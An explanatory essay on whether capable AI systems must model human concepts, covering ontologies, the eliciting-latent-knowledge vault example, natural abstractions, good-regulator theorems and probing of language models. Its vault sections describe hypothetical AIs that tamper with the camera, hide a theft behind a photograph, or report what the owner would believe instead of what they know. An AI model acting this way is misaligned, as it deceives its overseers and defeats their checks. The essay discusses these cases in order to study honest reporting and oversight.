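# Whether a capable AI must model human concepts, and whether it would use them

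## What it means for an AI to model a human ontology

People use human concepts when they question or instruct AI systems, such as when they ask whether a building is safe or a patient is in pain. An AI seems to need some internal grasp of these concepts to handle such requests well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about whether every sufficiently capable AI would have that grasp and about how much it would help.

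Philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what exists, but in AI research an ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or an AI uses to describe the world. A cook describes the contents of a pot as a stew that is nearly done, while a chemist might describe the same pot in terms of proteins, temperatures and reaction rates. One person can use both ontologies, and *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) says the same may be true of machines, since there is no reason to suppose that an agent (anything that chooses between actions) has exactly one ontology.

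### World models and latent variables

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how the world behaves, including how it responds to the agent's actions. Researchers now also use the term more loosely, even for video generators that produce realistic footage but have no notion of an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition. It recommends distinguishing these generators from predictive world models, which forecast the results of an agent's possible actions and so help it decide what to do. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), an earlier survey of work on robots that handle objects, found that the competing definitions share the idea of an internal representation of how an environment changes and how actions affect it, which a system can use to predict future states.

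People are part of the environment, so a world model can include them. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists seven components for the world model of an agent that runs on a language model. One is a model of other agents, including users, which current systems have only implicitly and in part. An AI that predicts a user well has, within its world model, a model of how that user describes the world. To model a human ontology is to have this nested model. The AI may or may not use the user's terms in its own descriptions.

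A latent variable is a quantity that an agent infers rather than observes directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable as observable to an agent making a particular decision if the agent has immediate access to its value at that time, and as latent otherwise. Its main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports don't include sunshine, but the AI can make a decent guess at it because sunshine affects the measurements they do include. Another example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet was latent for all of them until September 1846, when it became observable to Johann Galle through a telescope.

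But a human and an AI can have access to the same data and still differ in what they know. In another of their examples, a drone streams its camera feed and LiDAR readings (distances measured with a laser) to a human operator. The operator can't interpret the LiDAR readings, so the drone may have a much better estimate of what is in front of it.

Latent variables also depend on who builds the model. In a 1984 passage reprinted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), the statistician Brian Everitt warned that investigators find that scores on certain tests rise and fall together, name the common factor "verbal ability", and then treat it as a thing in its own right, when the name is only shorthand for the correlations. A second investigator could summarise the same scores differently. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025)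 starts from the general problem that two agents can make exactly the same predictions about everything they both observe while using quite different latent variables. It defines a person's variable as translatable from an AI's variables if it is a function of them, meaning that the values of the AI's variables determine its value.

### The vault

The standard example in this debate comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An owner keeps a diamond in a vault full of sensors and moving parts. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates it. One component of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out that sequence. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks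 best by the owner's standards. The owner sees only the camera footage and wants to know whether the diamond is still there.

Some sequences of actions end with a perfect picture and no diamond. The AI might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a photograph of it in front of the camera. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that produce the same picture. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and taken the diamond, so the owner can't tell from the picture which world she is in. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues recommend installing them, but decline to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat them all.

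The predictor correctly predicted the camera's picture. If it did so because its calculations included a photograph in front of the lens, then the machine already contains the information the owner lacks. In this sense, researchers say that the AI "believes" the diamond is gone. This use of the word need not involve much philosophy. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world, without taking up the theory of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues look at whether a system correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event, such as what the camera will show when the photograph falls over.

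The AI may not represent the diamond's location in the owner's terms. Christiano and colleagues imagine an owner with a single variable for the location, whose possible values include "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI may instead have one variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. A short procedure could then translate between the two by finding the points where there is diamond, checking which of the owner's options those coordinates fall under, and reporting that option. Real cases could be far messier. If a concept on one side has no simple counterpart on the other, which is called an ontology mismatch, there might be no short procedure at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* avoids this problem by using a formal model in which every variable has a unique name, a question consists of one of those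 names, and an honest answer reports the value that the agent believes the variable has. This simplification is reasonable for proving theorems about honesty, but it may not hold for the AI guarding the vault.

### Four abilities

When someone says that the AI "understands" the owner's question, they could have any of four abilities in mind:

- Predicting the owner's answer. Given a picture, the AI can forecast that the owner will say "yes, it's there".
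- Representing the diamond's location. Something inside the AI varies with where the stone really is, and the AI's forecasts of the world depend on it.
- Translating. The AI takes what it believes about the location and restates it as an answer in the owner's terms.
- Choosing actions because the diamond matters. The AI picks a plan because the plan keeps the stone in the vault, and would pick a different one if the stone's safety required it.

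People usually have these abilities together. A competent guard understands the owner's question, knows where the diamond is, tells the owner, and tries to keep it there. People may therefore assume that an AI with one of these abilities has the rest, and much of the disagreement over human concepts in AI depends on that assumption.

Here is a case of prediction without translation. Engineers train the vault AI to answer questions, using thousands of ordinary nights on which the owner looked at the picture and gave her verdict. Training leaves them with a system that takes the picture and works out what the owner would conclude from it. On every ordinary night it is right. On the night of the photograph it answers "yes", because that is what the owner would conclude from that picture. The predictor's information about the photograph plays no part in the answer. (Christiano and colleagues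 call a system like this a human simulator, and one that translates the AI's own belief a direct translator.)

The failure does not come from confusion about the words. Christiano and colleagues count a model as understanding a question if it can predict how humans would answer essentially any hypothetical question that would clarify its terms. The AI in this case could meet this standard. It could predict what the owner would say about a fake diamond, a stolen one, or one hidden behind a screen, and it would still say "yes" on the night of the photograph.

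Now suppose the engineers fix this, and the AI translates its beliefs. When the owner asks whether the diamond is there, the AI answers that it isn't, and that there is a photograph in front of the lens. But the search procedure still ranks plans by how good the predicted picture looks, and nobody has connected the AI's answers to the ranking. This AI can predict the owner's verdict, represent the diamond's location and translate its belief, but it will still choose the plan with the photograph if that plan gives the better picture, and it would say so if asked. The diamond affects its choices only as one way of getting a picture of a diamond. *Ontology identification*, an article on alignment theory, makes the same observation about an idealised agent with practically unlimited computing power. If its designers make it want pictures of diamonds, it can take over its own webcam and show itself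 as many as it likes.

Honest answers would still be very useful to the owner, who could veto the plan before the AI carried it out. Christiano and colleagues have this use in mind. But the owner would veto the plan out of concern for the diamond, and the AI need not share that concern.

An AI that aims to keep the diamond in the vault must have something in its world model that represents the diamond. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes this point with an agent that maximises the number of paperclips, whose world model has to include paperclips. It adds that such a goal may lose its connection to paperclips if the model later changes. Representing an object doesn't by itself give an AI a goal about that object.

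### Using a concept and modelling it

An agent with a nested model of a user can model a concept without using it. It then predicts how others reason with the concept, but doesn't use the concept in its own reasoning about the world.

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. A historian of chemistry can predict how a phlogiston theorist would explain an experiment, even one that no such theorist ever ran. She knows the theorist would say that a candle goes out in a sealed jar because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold, and that heating an ore with charcoal yields metal because the charcoal passes its phlogiston to the ore. But the theory has no influence on her own expectations about experiments. When she predicts how the weight of a piece of magnesium will change as it burns, she thinks about oxygen and expects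 the product to be heavier.

Modelling a concept well can involve reasoning with it and drawing all its inferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Thomas Kuhn held that historians can understand certain older statements only by setting aside current conceptions that would distort them. Small groups of terms get their meaning from one another, and a later theory may sort the same objects into classes that cut across the old ones, so word-for-word translation fails. The historian therefore has to learn to reason in the old vocabulary. The difference between this and using the concept is what the conclusions are for, and the historian uses hers to predict what somebody would say.

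The same test applies to the vault. If engineers could delete the AI's model of its owner and leave everything else in place, the AI might lose only its ability to forecast the owner's remarks and still track the stone as well as ever with its point-by-point map of space. In that case, it had been modelling the owner's concept of a diamond without using it. The phlogiston case proves that it is possible to model a concept without using it, but it is weak evidence that this is likely for diamonds, because chemists dropped phlogiston for good reasons and the concept of a diamond is still a very handy way to keep track of one.

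### Whose ontology

Humans do not quite share a single ontology. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to make similarity judgements about animals or politicians, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. When asked the same question again, people repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. From how the answers clustered, the researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning in the population. Participants were mostly unaware of this variation. Across most levels of actual agreement, they guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, studied eight everyday categories and found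 that for most of them people fell into subgroups with different criteria for membership.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret, because the differences between people may never show up in simple questions about clear cases. How similar a finch is to a whale is an odd question, and two people who answer it differently will still point at the same bird. Marti and colleagues' participants nearly all agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers.

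People's concepts can differ in borderline cases. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of the word, although botanists classify it as a fruit. An AI that has to say whether a tomato is a fruit therefore needs to know who is asking. The same problem can arise with the vault. If the AI has moved the diamond into a safe built into the vault's outer wall, the owner may say that it is still in the vault, while her insurer, reading the policy, may say that it is not. The questioner's ontology is the one that matters. Friedl and colleagues settle a related ambiguity in the same way, by taking "latent" knowledge to mean knowledge of what is latent for the party asking the questions.

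The remaining questions are whether an AI capable enough to run the vault must also be able to model the vault owner's concepts and, if it can, what that implies about the answers it gives and the goals it pursues.

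## The argument that a capable agent must model human concepts

The owner of the vault can ask her AI things that nobody asked it in training, such as whether the diamond survived a flood or whether a guard could have swapped it for a smaller one. If the AI keeps getting such questions right, it is tempting to conclude that it has some internal grasp of what diamonds, guards and swaps are. In steps, the reasoning is:

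1. The AI correctly answers questions framed in human concepts, including in situations it has never met.
2. No stored list of answers could cover all those situations.
3. So the AI works out its answers from what it observes, and because they come out right, something inside it must vary with what the questions are about.
4. If something inside an AI varies with what a human concept picks out, and the AI relies on it to answer, then it is a model of that concept.
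5. So the AI models human concepts.

The claim about stored lists is hard to dispute. Even a camera with ten rows of ten black-or-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ pictures (more than 10³⁰), and no machine could store an answer for each. Engineers could replace the list with a rule, such as answering "yes" whenever a bright patch appears above the pedestal, but an AI that applies a rule is already working out its answers rather than looking them up.

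A rule like that also shows a gap in the next step of the argument. On ordinary nights the bright patch is there exactly when the diamond is, so the AI can answer correctly by tracking only brightness, but it answers wrongly on the night of the photograph. How closely something inside the AI has to track the diamond therefore depends on how varied the unfamiliar situations are. It also depends on what counts as correct. If the engineers mark an answer correct whenever the owner agrees with it, the AI only needs to predict her opinion well.

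Variation alone is a weak test for a model, since the raw pixels of the camera's picture also vary with the diamond. The philosopher Imran Thobani argues for a stricter test in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), under which a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent has to be able to use these representations to guide its behaviour. The pixels fail this test, but a component would pass if it predicted the reading of a scale under the pedestal and the AI used that prediction when planning.

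The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which covers only AIs that answer human-framed questions well. People usually want a conclusion about every sufficiently capable AI, so they must also show that any such AI could answer these questions. None of the five steps supports this. An AI might be very good at designing turbines without ever having faced a question about whether a patient is in pain.

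Two claims could fill the gap in the argument. The first is that any good learner finds human concepts, whatever its purpose. The second is that an AI may have different concepts of its own, but has to model people's concepts because it predicts people or deals with them.

### Concepts that any good learner would find

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners converge on the same concepts. Its best-known advocate is the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who explained it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The hypothesis starts from the observation that most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference far away. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* treats the abstract description of a thing as the information about it that is relevant to distant things. The exact positions of the molecules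 in a gas matter to their immediate neighbours, but at the other end of the room only quantities like pressure and temperature matter. Any learner that makes predictions at a distance, human or machine, has a reason to keep those quantities and drop the rest. If everyday human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, an AI that learns about the same world should arrive at them too.

Wentworth and Lorell turned part of this idea into mathematics. They consider a latent variable Λ and two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

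- Mediation. Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Everything that one part reveals about the other goes through Λ.
- Redundancy. Each part is enough to determine Λ by itself, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then flips it another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 700 heads, she should expect about 700 in the second. The bias explains this connection. If she already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first batch would tell her nothing more about the second, so the bias satisfies mediation. And either batch alone reveals the bias, usually to within about three percentage points, so it also satisfies redundancy, at least approximately. (No batch could fix the bias to every decimal place.)

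Suppose the latent consists of the coin's bias and a useless detail, the result of the seventeenth flip in the first batch. The two batches are still independent given this latent, but redundancy fails because the second batch doesn't reveal that result. Redundancy can also fail for the bias alone if the batches are too small, since three flips, for example, provide very little information about a coin's bias.

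The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because information can get from one batch to the other only through Bob's latent. Both batches carry the information in Alice's latent, so Bob's must carry it too. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either entire batch as his latent, since the batches are independent once one of them is fully known. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in either case, so each batch must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

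Small errors in the two conditions weaken the conclusion only to a limited extent. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which one latent is the coin's bias and the other is whether heads or tails is in the majority. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is close to a half. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. Their theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

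When this is applied to AI, Alice is a person and Bob is the AI. If the person's concept is a natural latent, the AI's own latents determine the concept's value, even if the AI was never designed with people in mind. The result requires the person and the AI to make exactly the same predictions about the two observables, which is hard to satisfy if the AI is much better at predicting. They must also agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts.

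Saying that one latent "determines" another is also a weaker claim than it looks. If Bob's latent is the complete record of 1,000 flips, he could calculate the bias from it, but nothing in his head need correspond to the bias. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect that something would. The natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables, so a predictor with limited capacity will tend to keep it and discard the rest. Bob would need 1,000 bits to store the flips, but only about ten to store the number of heads. They offer this as an intuition about many kinds of optimised system, and haven't proved it.

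How many human concepts are natural latents is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the candidate meanings before hearing the words. This is good evidence that people converge on the same concepts, but people also share a brain design, which an AI might not share. Wentworth and Lorell also mention evidence from inside trained models, which bears more directly on AI.

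The concept of a diamond looks like a good candidate for one that a capable agent must model, because a stone's hardness, its weight and the way it bends light are all evidence of whether it is a diamond. The usefulness of the concept of an insult depends more on what the learner studies. It is useful to a learner that watches people, because the face of the person addressed and the reaction of the bystanders both reveal whether a remark was an insult, and knowing that it was one explains much of the connection between them. A learner that studied only acoustics would have no use for the concept, because nothing in the sound of a remark makes it an insult.

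### Modelling people in order to deal with them

An AI that sells coats might describe each one by its fibre density and the heat lost through each square metre, with no entry for "warm". But customers ask for warm coats and return the ones they find too cold. To keep returns down, the AI has to predict which coats a particular customer will count as warm, which might depend on where she lives and what she wore last winter. Some part of the AI has to model how she uses the word, even if the AI never describes coats that way for its own purposes.

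This argument covers even concepts that nothing in nature singles out, such as the tax category that puts tomatoes among the vegetables.

But this argument also has a weaker conclusion than the argument that any good learner would find the same concepts. If any good learner would find the concept of a diamond, then the AI's own representation of the vault should contain the diamond, or at least enough information to work out where it is. An AI that only has to deal with the diamond's owner may model her concept without using it in its own representation of the vault, and it would need that model of her concept just as much if it meant to deceive her.

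How good an agent's model of people has to be depends on how it deals with them. A ticket barrier deals with thousands of people a day and only needs to detect whether they have paid. A negotiator needs to know what the other side would consider fair. It seems obvious that beyond some point between these two cases, an agent can't succeed without a real model of the people it deals with, but it is surprisingly hard to prove that success at even one task requires a model.

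### The good regulator theorem

The most famous attempt at this argument is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). It is about regulators, which respond to disturbances in a way that controls the outcome. One of its examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird may come from any angle and the wind may blow from any direction. The outcome Z depends on both the hunter's response R and the state S of everything else.

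They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied and evenly spread. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response, h(s), when the system is in state s.

The proof is short. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and the entropy would fall, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All its responses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use only one of them without raising the entropy.

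The standard complaint is that Conant and Ashby's definition of a model isn't what anyone means by the word. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the function from states to responses could be constant, so that the regulator responds the same way in every state. A wedge holding a door open does the same thing in any wind, so by this definition it is a model of the wind. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) says Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. He adds that their proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

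The title also overstates the theorem. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex. And low entropy is an odd measure of success. A fire brigade that let every building burn down would score perfectly, because the outcome would never vary.

Thobani concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, since its definition of a model also fits systems that don't use one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a version of the theorem that defines a model differently. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates in response to its senses. But they acknowledge that these beliefs may be trivial, and that they belong as much to the observer's description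 of the system as to the system itself. This result is too weak to support a claim about human concepts.

Wentworth's own repair is more useful here. The regulator receives information in two stages. It first sees X and stores a summary M of it, then receives Y, which determines its task. M should be as small as possible without making the regulator's later choices worse. Wentworth proves that if the possible tasks are varied enough, M must contain exactly the probabilities the regulator should assign to the system's states after seeing X. "Varied enough" means that whenever two values of X lead to different probabilities, at least one possible task has a different best strategy under each.

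The regulator is like a student taking notes for an exam without knowing the questions. If she has to keep the notes short, she will write down everything that could help her answer a possible question and leave out the rest.

### What adaptable agents must have learned

More recent theorems drop the requirement that the agent store as little as possible, and concern what can be inferred from its success alone. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They describe the environment with a causal model, which consists of a diagram showing which variables directly affect which others and the probabilities that go with it. The agent makes a single decision and receives a payoff. They assume that the decision doesn't influence the variables the payoff depends on, and that the best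 decision depends on the environment's probabilities. The changes to the environment include fixing a variable at some value, shifting its values, and random mixtures of such interventions.

They prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, an agent's optimal decisions across all these changes determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the payoff. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how spread out the payoffs are without changing their average. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links.

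An agent's decisions can reveal its probability estimates even if it never makes a forecast. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. It loses 1 point for carrying the umbrella and 3 for getting wet, so it should carry the umbrella if the chance of rain is above one third. Experimenters announce that they will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance becomes q + (1 − q)p. The experimenters gradually raise q, and the agent starts carrying the umbrella when q passes one sixth. Setting the total equal to one third gives p = 1/5, which is the agent's estimate of the natural chance of rain.

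Richens and Everitt's algorithm applies the same method to every upstream variable. They tested it on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, and recovered approximate causal models from imperfect agents. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory.

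*General agents contain world models* concerns new goals instead of new environments. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current state. Every state can be reached from every other, the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, and there are at least two actions. The agent follows a fixed rule that gives an action for each goal and history. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out the steps of a repair in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

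Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, which is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. For n greater than 1, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of one half, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points if the goal length n is 101, and within 2.4 if n is 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

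In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a lever in the vault jams 30% of the time and the agent has to pull it 100 times. The agent can bet that the lever will jam at most r times or that it will jam more than r times, and its actions show which bet it has chosen. When r is small, an optimal agent bets on more than r jams. As the experimenters raise r, the agent switches bets at about 30, so they can infer that the lever jams about 30% of the time. An agent that isn't optimal may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

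Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent must achieve all its goals immediately after its first action, even perfect behaviour isn't enough to work out useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is best. For example, it can always choose the better of two levers without knowing how often either works.

They also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

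These are much better theorems than Conant and Ashby's. A door wedge can't meet their standard of competence, because it can't pursue different goals or adapt to different environments. But Richens and colleagues are clear that their proof shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems apply to the variables that an agent's tasks depend on. Richens and Everitt recover only the variables that causally affect the payoff, so the umbrella agent needs to know about air pressure if it affects rain, but not whether its owner finds rain depressing. Wentworth's regulator stores only what some possible task could require. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes a similar view of practical systems, in which different models may represent different parts of the world depending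 on what is useful for prediction and decisions. So unless an agent's tasks involve human concepts, the theorems don't imply that it must model them.

Many tasks depend on human judgements. If an agent's payoff depends on whether a customer returns a coat, it also depends on the customer's judgement and whatever shapes that judgement. An AI that plans a dam and needs the town council's approval has to predict what the councillors will regard as fair compensation, even though nobody gave it the goal of being fair. The argument is strong for an agent that can pursue almost any long-term goal in a world full of people, because it will repeatedly have to deal with their opinions. It is also strong for an AI whose whole job is answering people's questions.

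Even then, the theorems don't show that the agent has the concept in its own ontology. Richens and Everitt choose the variables that describe the environment, and Richens and colleagues choose the states that express the goals, so the recovered models are described in those terms. Richens and colleagues say that they set out to recover the true workings of the environment, not the model the agent uses to choose its actions. If an experimenter describes the vault in terms of diamonds, the recovered model will also be in terms of diamonds, however the AI represents the vault internally.

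Richens and colleagues' result also assumes an agent that sees everything, while many human concepts are about things nobody observes directly, like the real location of the diamond on the night of the photograph. They acknowledge that it isn't clear what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to that case, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) seeks similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

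The argument is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 1%, n is 101 and the failure rate is 10%, the error bound is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard of competence and still treat the transition as impossible, and a thief with a photograph may well be that rare.

Some capable agents will never be asked about human matters. An AI might, for example, keep the plasma stable in a fusion reactor, pursuing long sequences of goals and adapting to every fault in the magnets. The theorems give good reason to think that it has learned how currents and magnetic fields behave. It probably also has something close to the human concept of temperature, because any learner in its position would find temperature a useful summary. But if none of its tasks depend on people, there is no reason to expect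 it to model what its operators mean by "pain" or "a fair price".

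## Whether present AI systems contain human concepts

The most widely used AI systems are language models, which learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. This makes them at least as likely as any other kind of AI to learn human concepts. The controller of a fusion reactor, by contrast, may have no use for the concept of pain. Researchers can check how far a language model has learned human concepts by inspecting its internals while it runs.

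### The case that AI concepts are alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, doubts that AI systems share our concepts. His essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly, including that an AI doesn't think like people and is alien to them on a staggering scale. He argues that nobody is on course to solve the problems on his list in time, though he doesn't claim they would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

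There is a good case for his view. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) are open to the idea that language models have beliefs, but they point out that these models don't share the brain's architecture or our evolutionary history. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word by whatever means, and the categories most useful for this could group things differently from ours. A model might have no category for stews but a useful one for dishes that food writers describe in long sentences.

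A model might also lack a concept that people have. Suppose it answers questions about whether things float by using one rule for wood, another for iron, another for anything with the word "hull" nearby, and thousands more. These rules could cover nearly every question people think to ask without any concept of density, and they would take up far less space than a stored list of answers.

People usually find out whether someone has a concept by asking a few well-chosen questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this works for people and may fail for AI. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. They call a minimal set of questions a "keystone" if the correct interpretation is the only one people might hold that gets every question right. Someone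 who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way, so a teacher can catch her mistake quickly. But if a model can misunderstand haikus in ways that no person would, it might answer the teacher's questions correctly and still have the wrong concept.

This makes exam results weaker evidence of human concepts, but it isn't evidence that a model's concepts are alien. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that it is a mistake to infer how a system works from its training objective. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to hold true beliefs about many things as a by-product. A next-word predictor could likewise acquire the concept of a stew because it makes recipes easier to predict.

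### Three tests of having a concept

Researchers can look for more than correct answers. Three tests are useful:

- Reading. From the model's internal activity, researchers can work out whether the concept applies to whatever the model is processing.
- Intervention. When researchers change that activity, the model's answers change accordingly.
- Consistency. The model applies the concept in the same way across different wordings, subjects and tasks.

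Researchers usually train a probe to read a concept. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one as a long list of numbers. A series of layers updates these numbers, called activations, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. A probe is a separate, usually very simple model that receives some of the activations but not the text. For example, researchers might record a model's activations for thousands of pictures, train a probe to predict from them whether a picture contains a cat, and check whether it also works on new pictures.

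In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher Chalmers describes a well-known experiment. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white tiles on a grid. Using probes, they could tell from the network's activations whether, say, square e4 held a black tile. When the activations are altered so that the probe indicates a white tile there instead, the network makes moves that are more appropriate for a white tile.

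The probe's success would have been much weaker evidence without the intervention. A probe could learn to detect the diamond even from the vault camera's raw pixels, and a language model's activations may likewise carry information that its later layers never use.

A probe can also detect the wrong property. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to detect whether a language model registers a statement as true. The probes were over 80% accurate on a dataset of common facts, with statements like "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations like "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had therefore found something other than truth. Many other properties coincide with truth on a typical dataset, such as being easy to verify online.

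Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for treating something inside a language model as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy. What researchers read off should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
- Coherence. Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the belief, and the method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
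- Uniformity. The model should encode truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- Use. The model should rely on the representation when it works out what to write.

Coherence and uniformity are both forms of consistency. There is weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern of activity that marks a statement as true seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

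It is harder to show that a model uses a belief than that it uses a grammatical concept. If researchers edit a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to write "is" instead of "are". But true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so how a change of belief should affect a model's answers depends on the model's goal.

Passing the intervention test doesn't guarantee consistency either. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed something that affected the model's answers, but it was narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

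### How closely the categories match

The first comparisons with people used fairly crude models. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 concepts. The models were close to people on aspects such as emotion but weaker on sensory and motor aspects, as one would expect of systems that learned mostly from text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images.

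*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) looked at the representations that language models form while inferring concepts from context. The representations converged on a shared structure that predicted people's judgements and closely matched patterns of activity in the human brain. This is good evidence that human-like structure can be read from the models' representations, but it isn't evidence that the models use that structure as people do.

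Minyoung Huh and colleagues had already proposed in 2024 that such convergence is general. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if some train on images and others on text. This hypothesis is closely related to the natural abstraction hypothesis. But models could converge with each other without converging on human concepts, since they have much in common that people don't share, including similar architectures and training methods.

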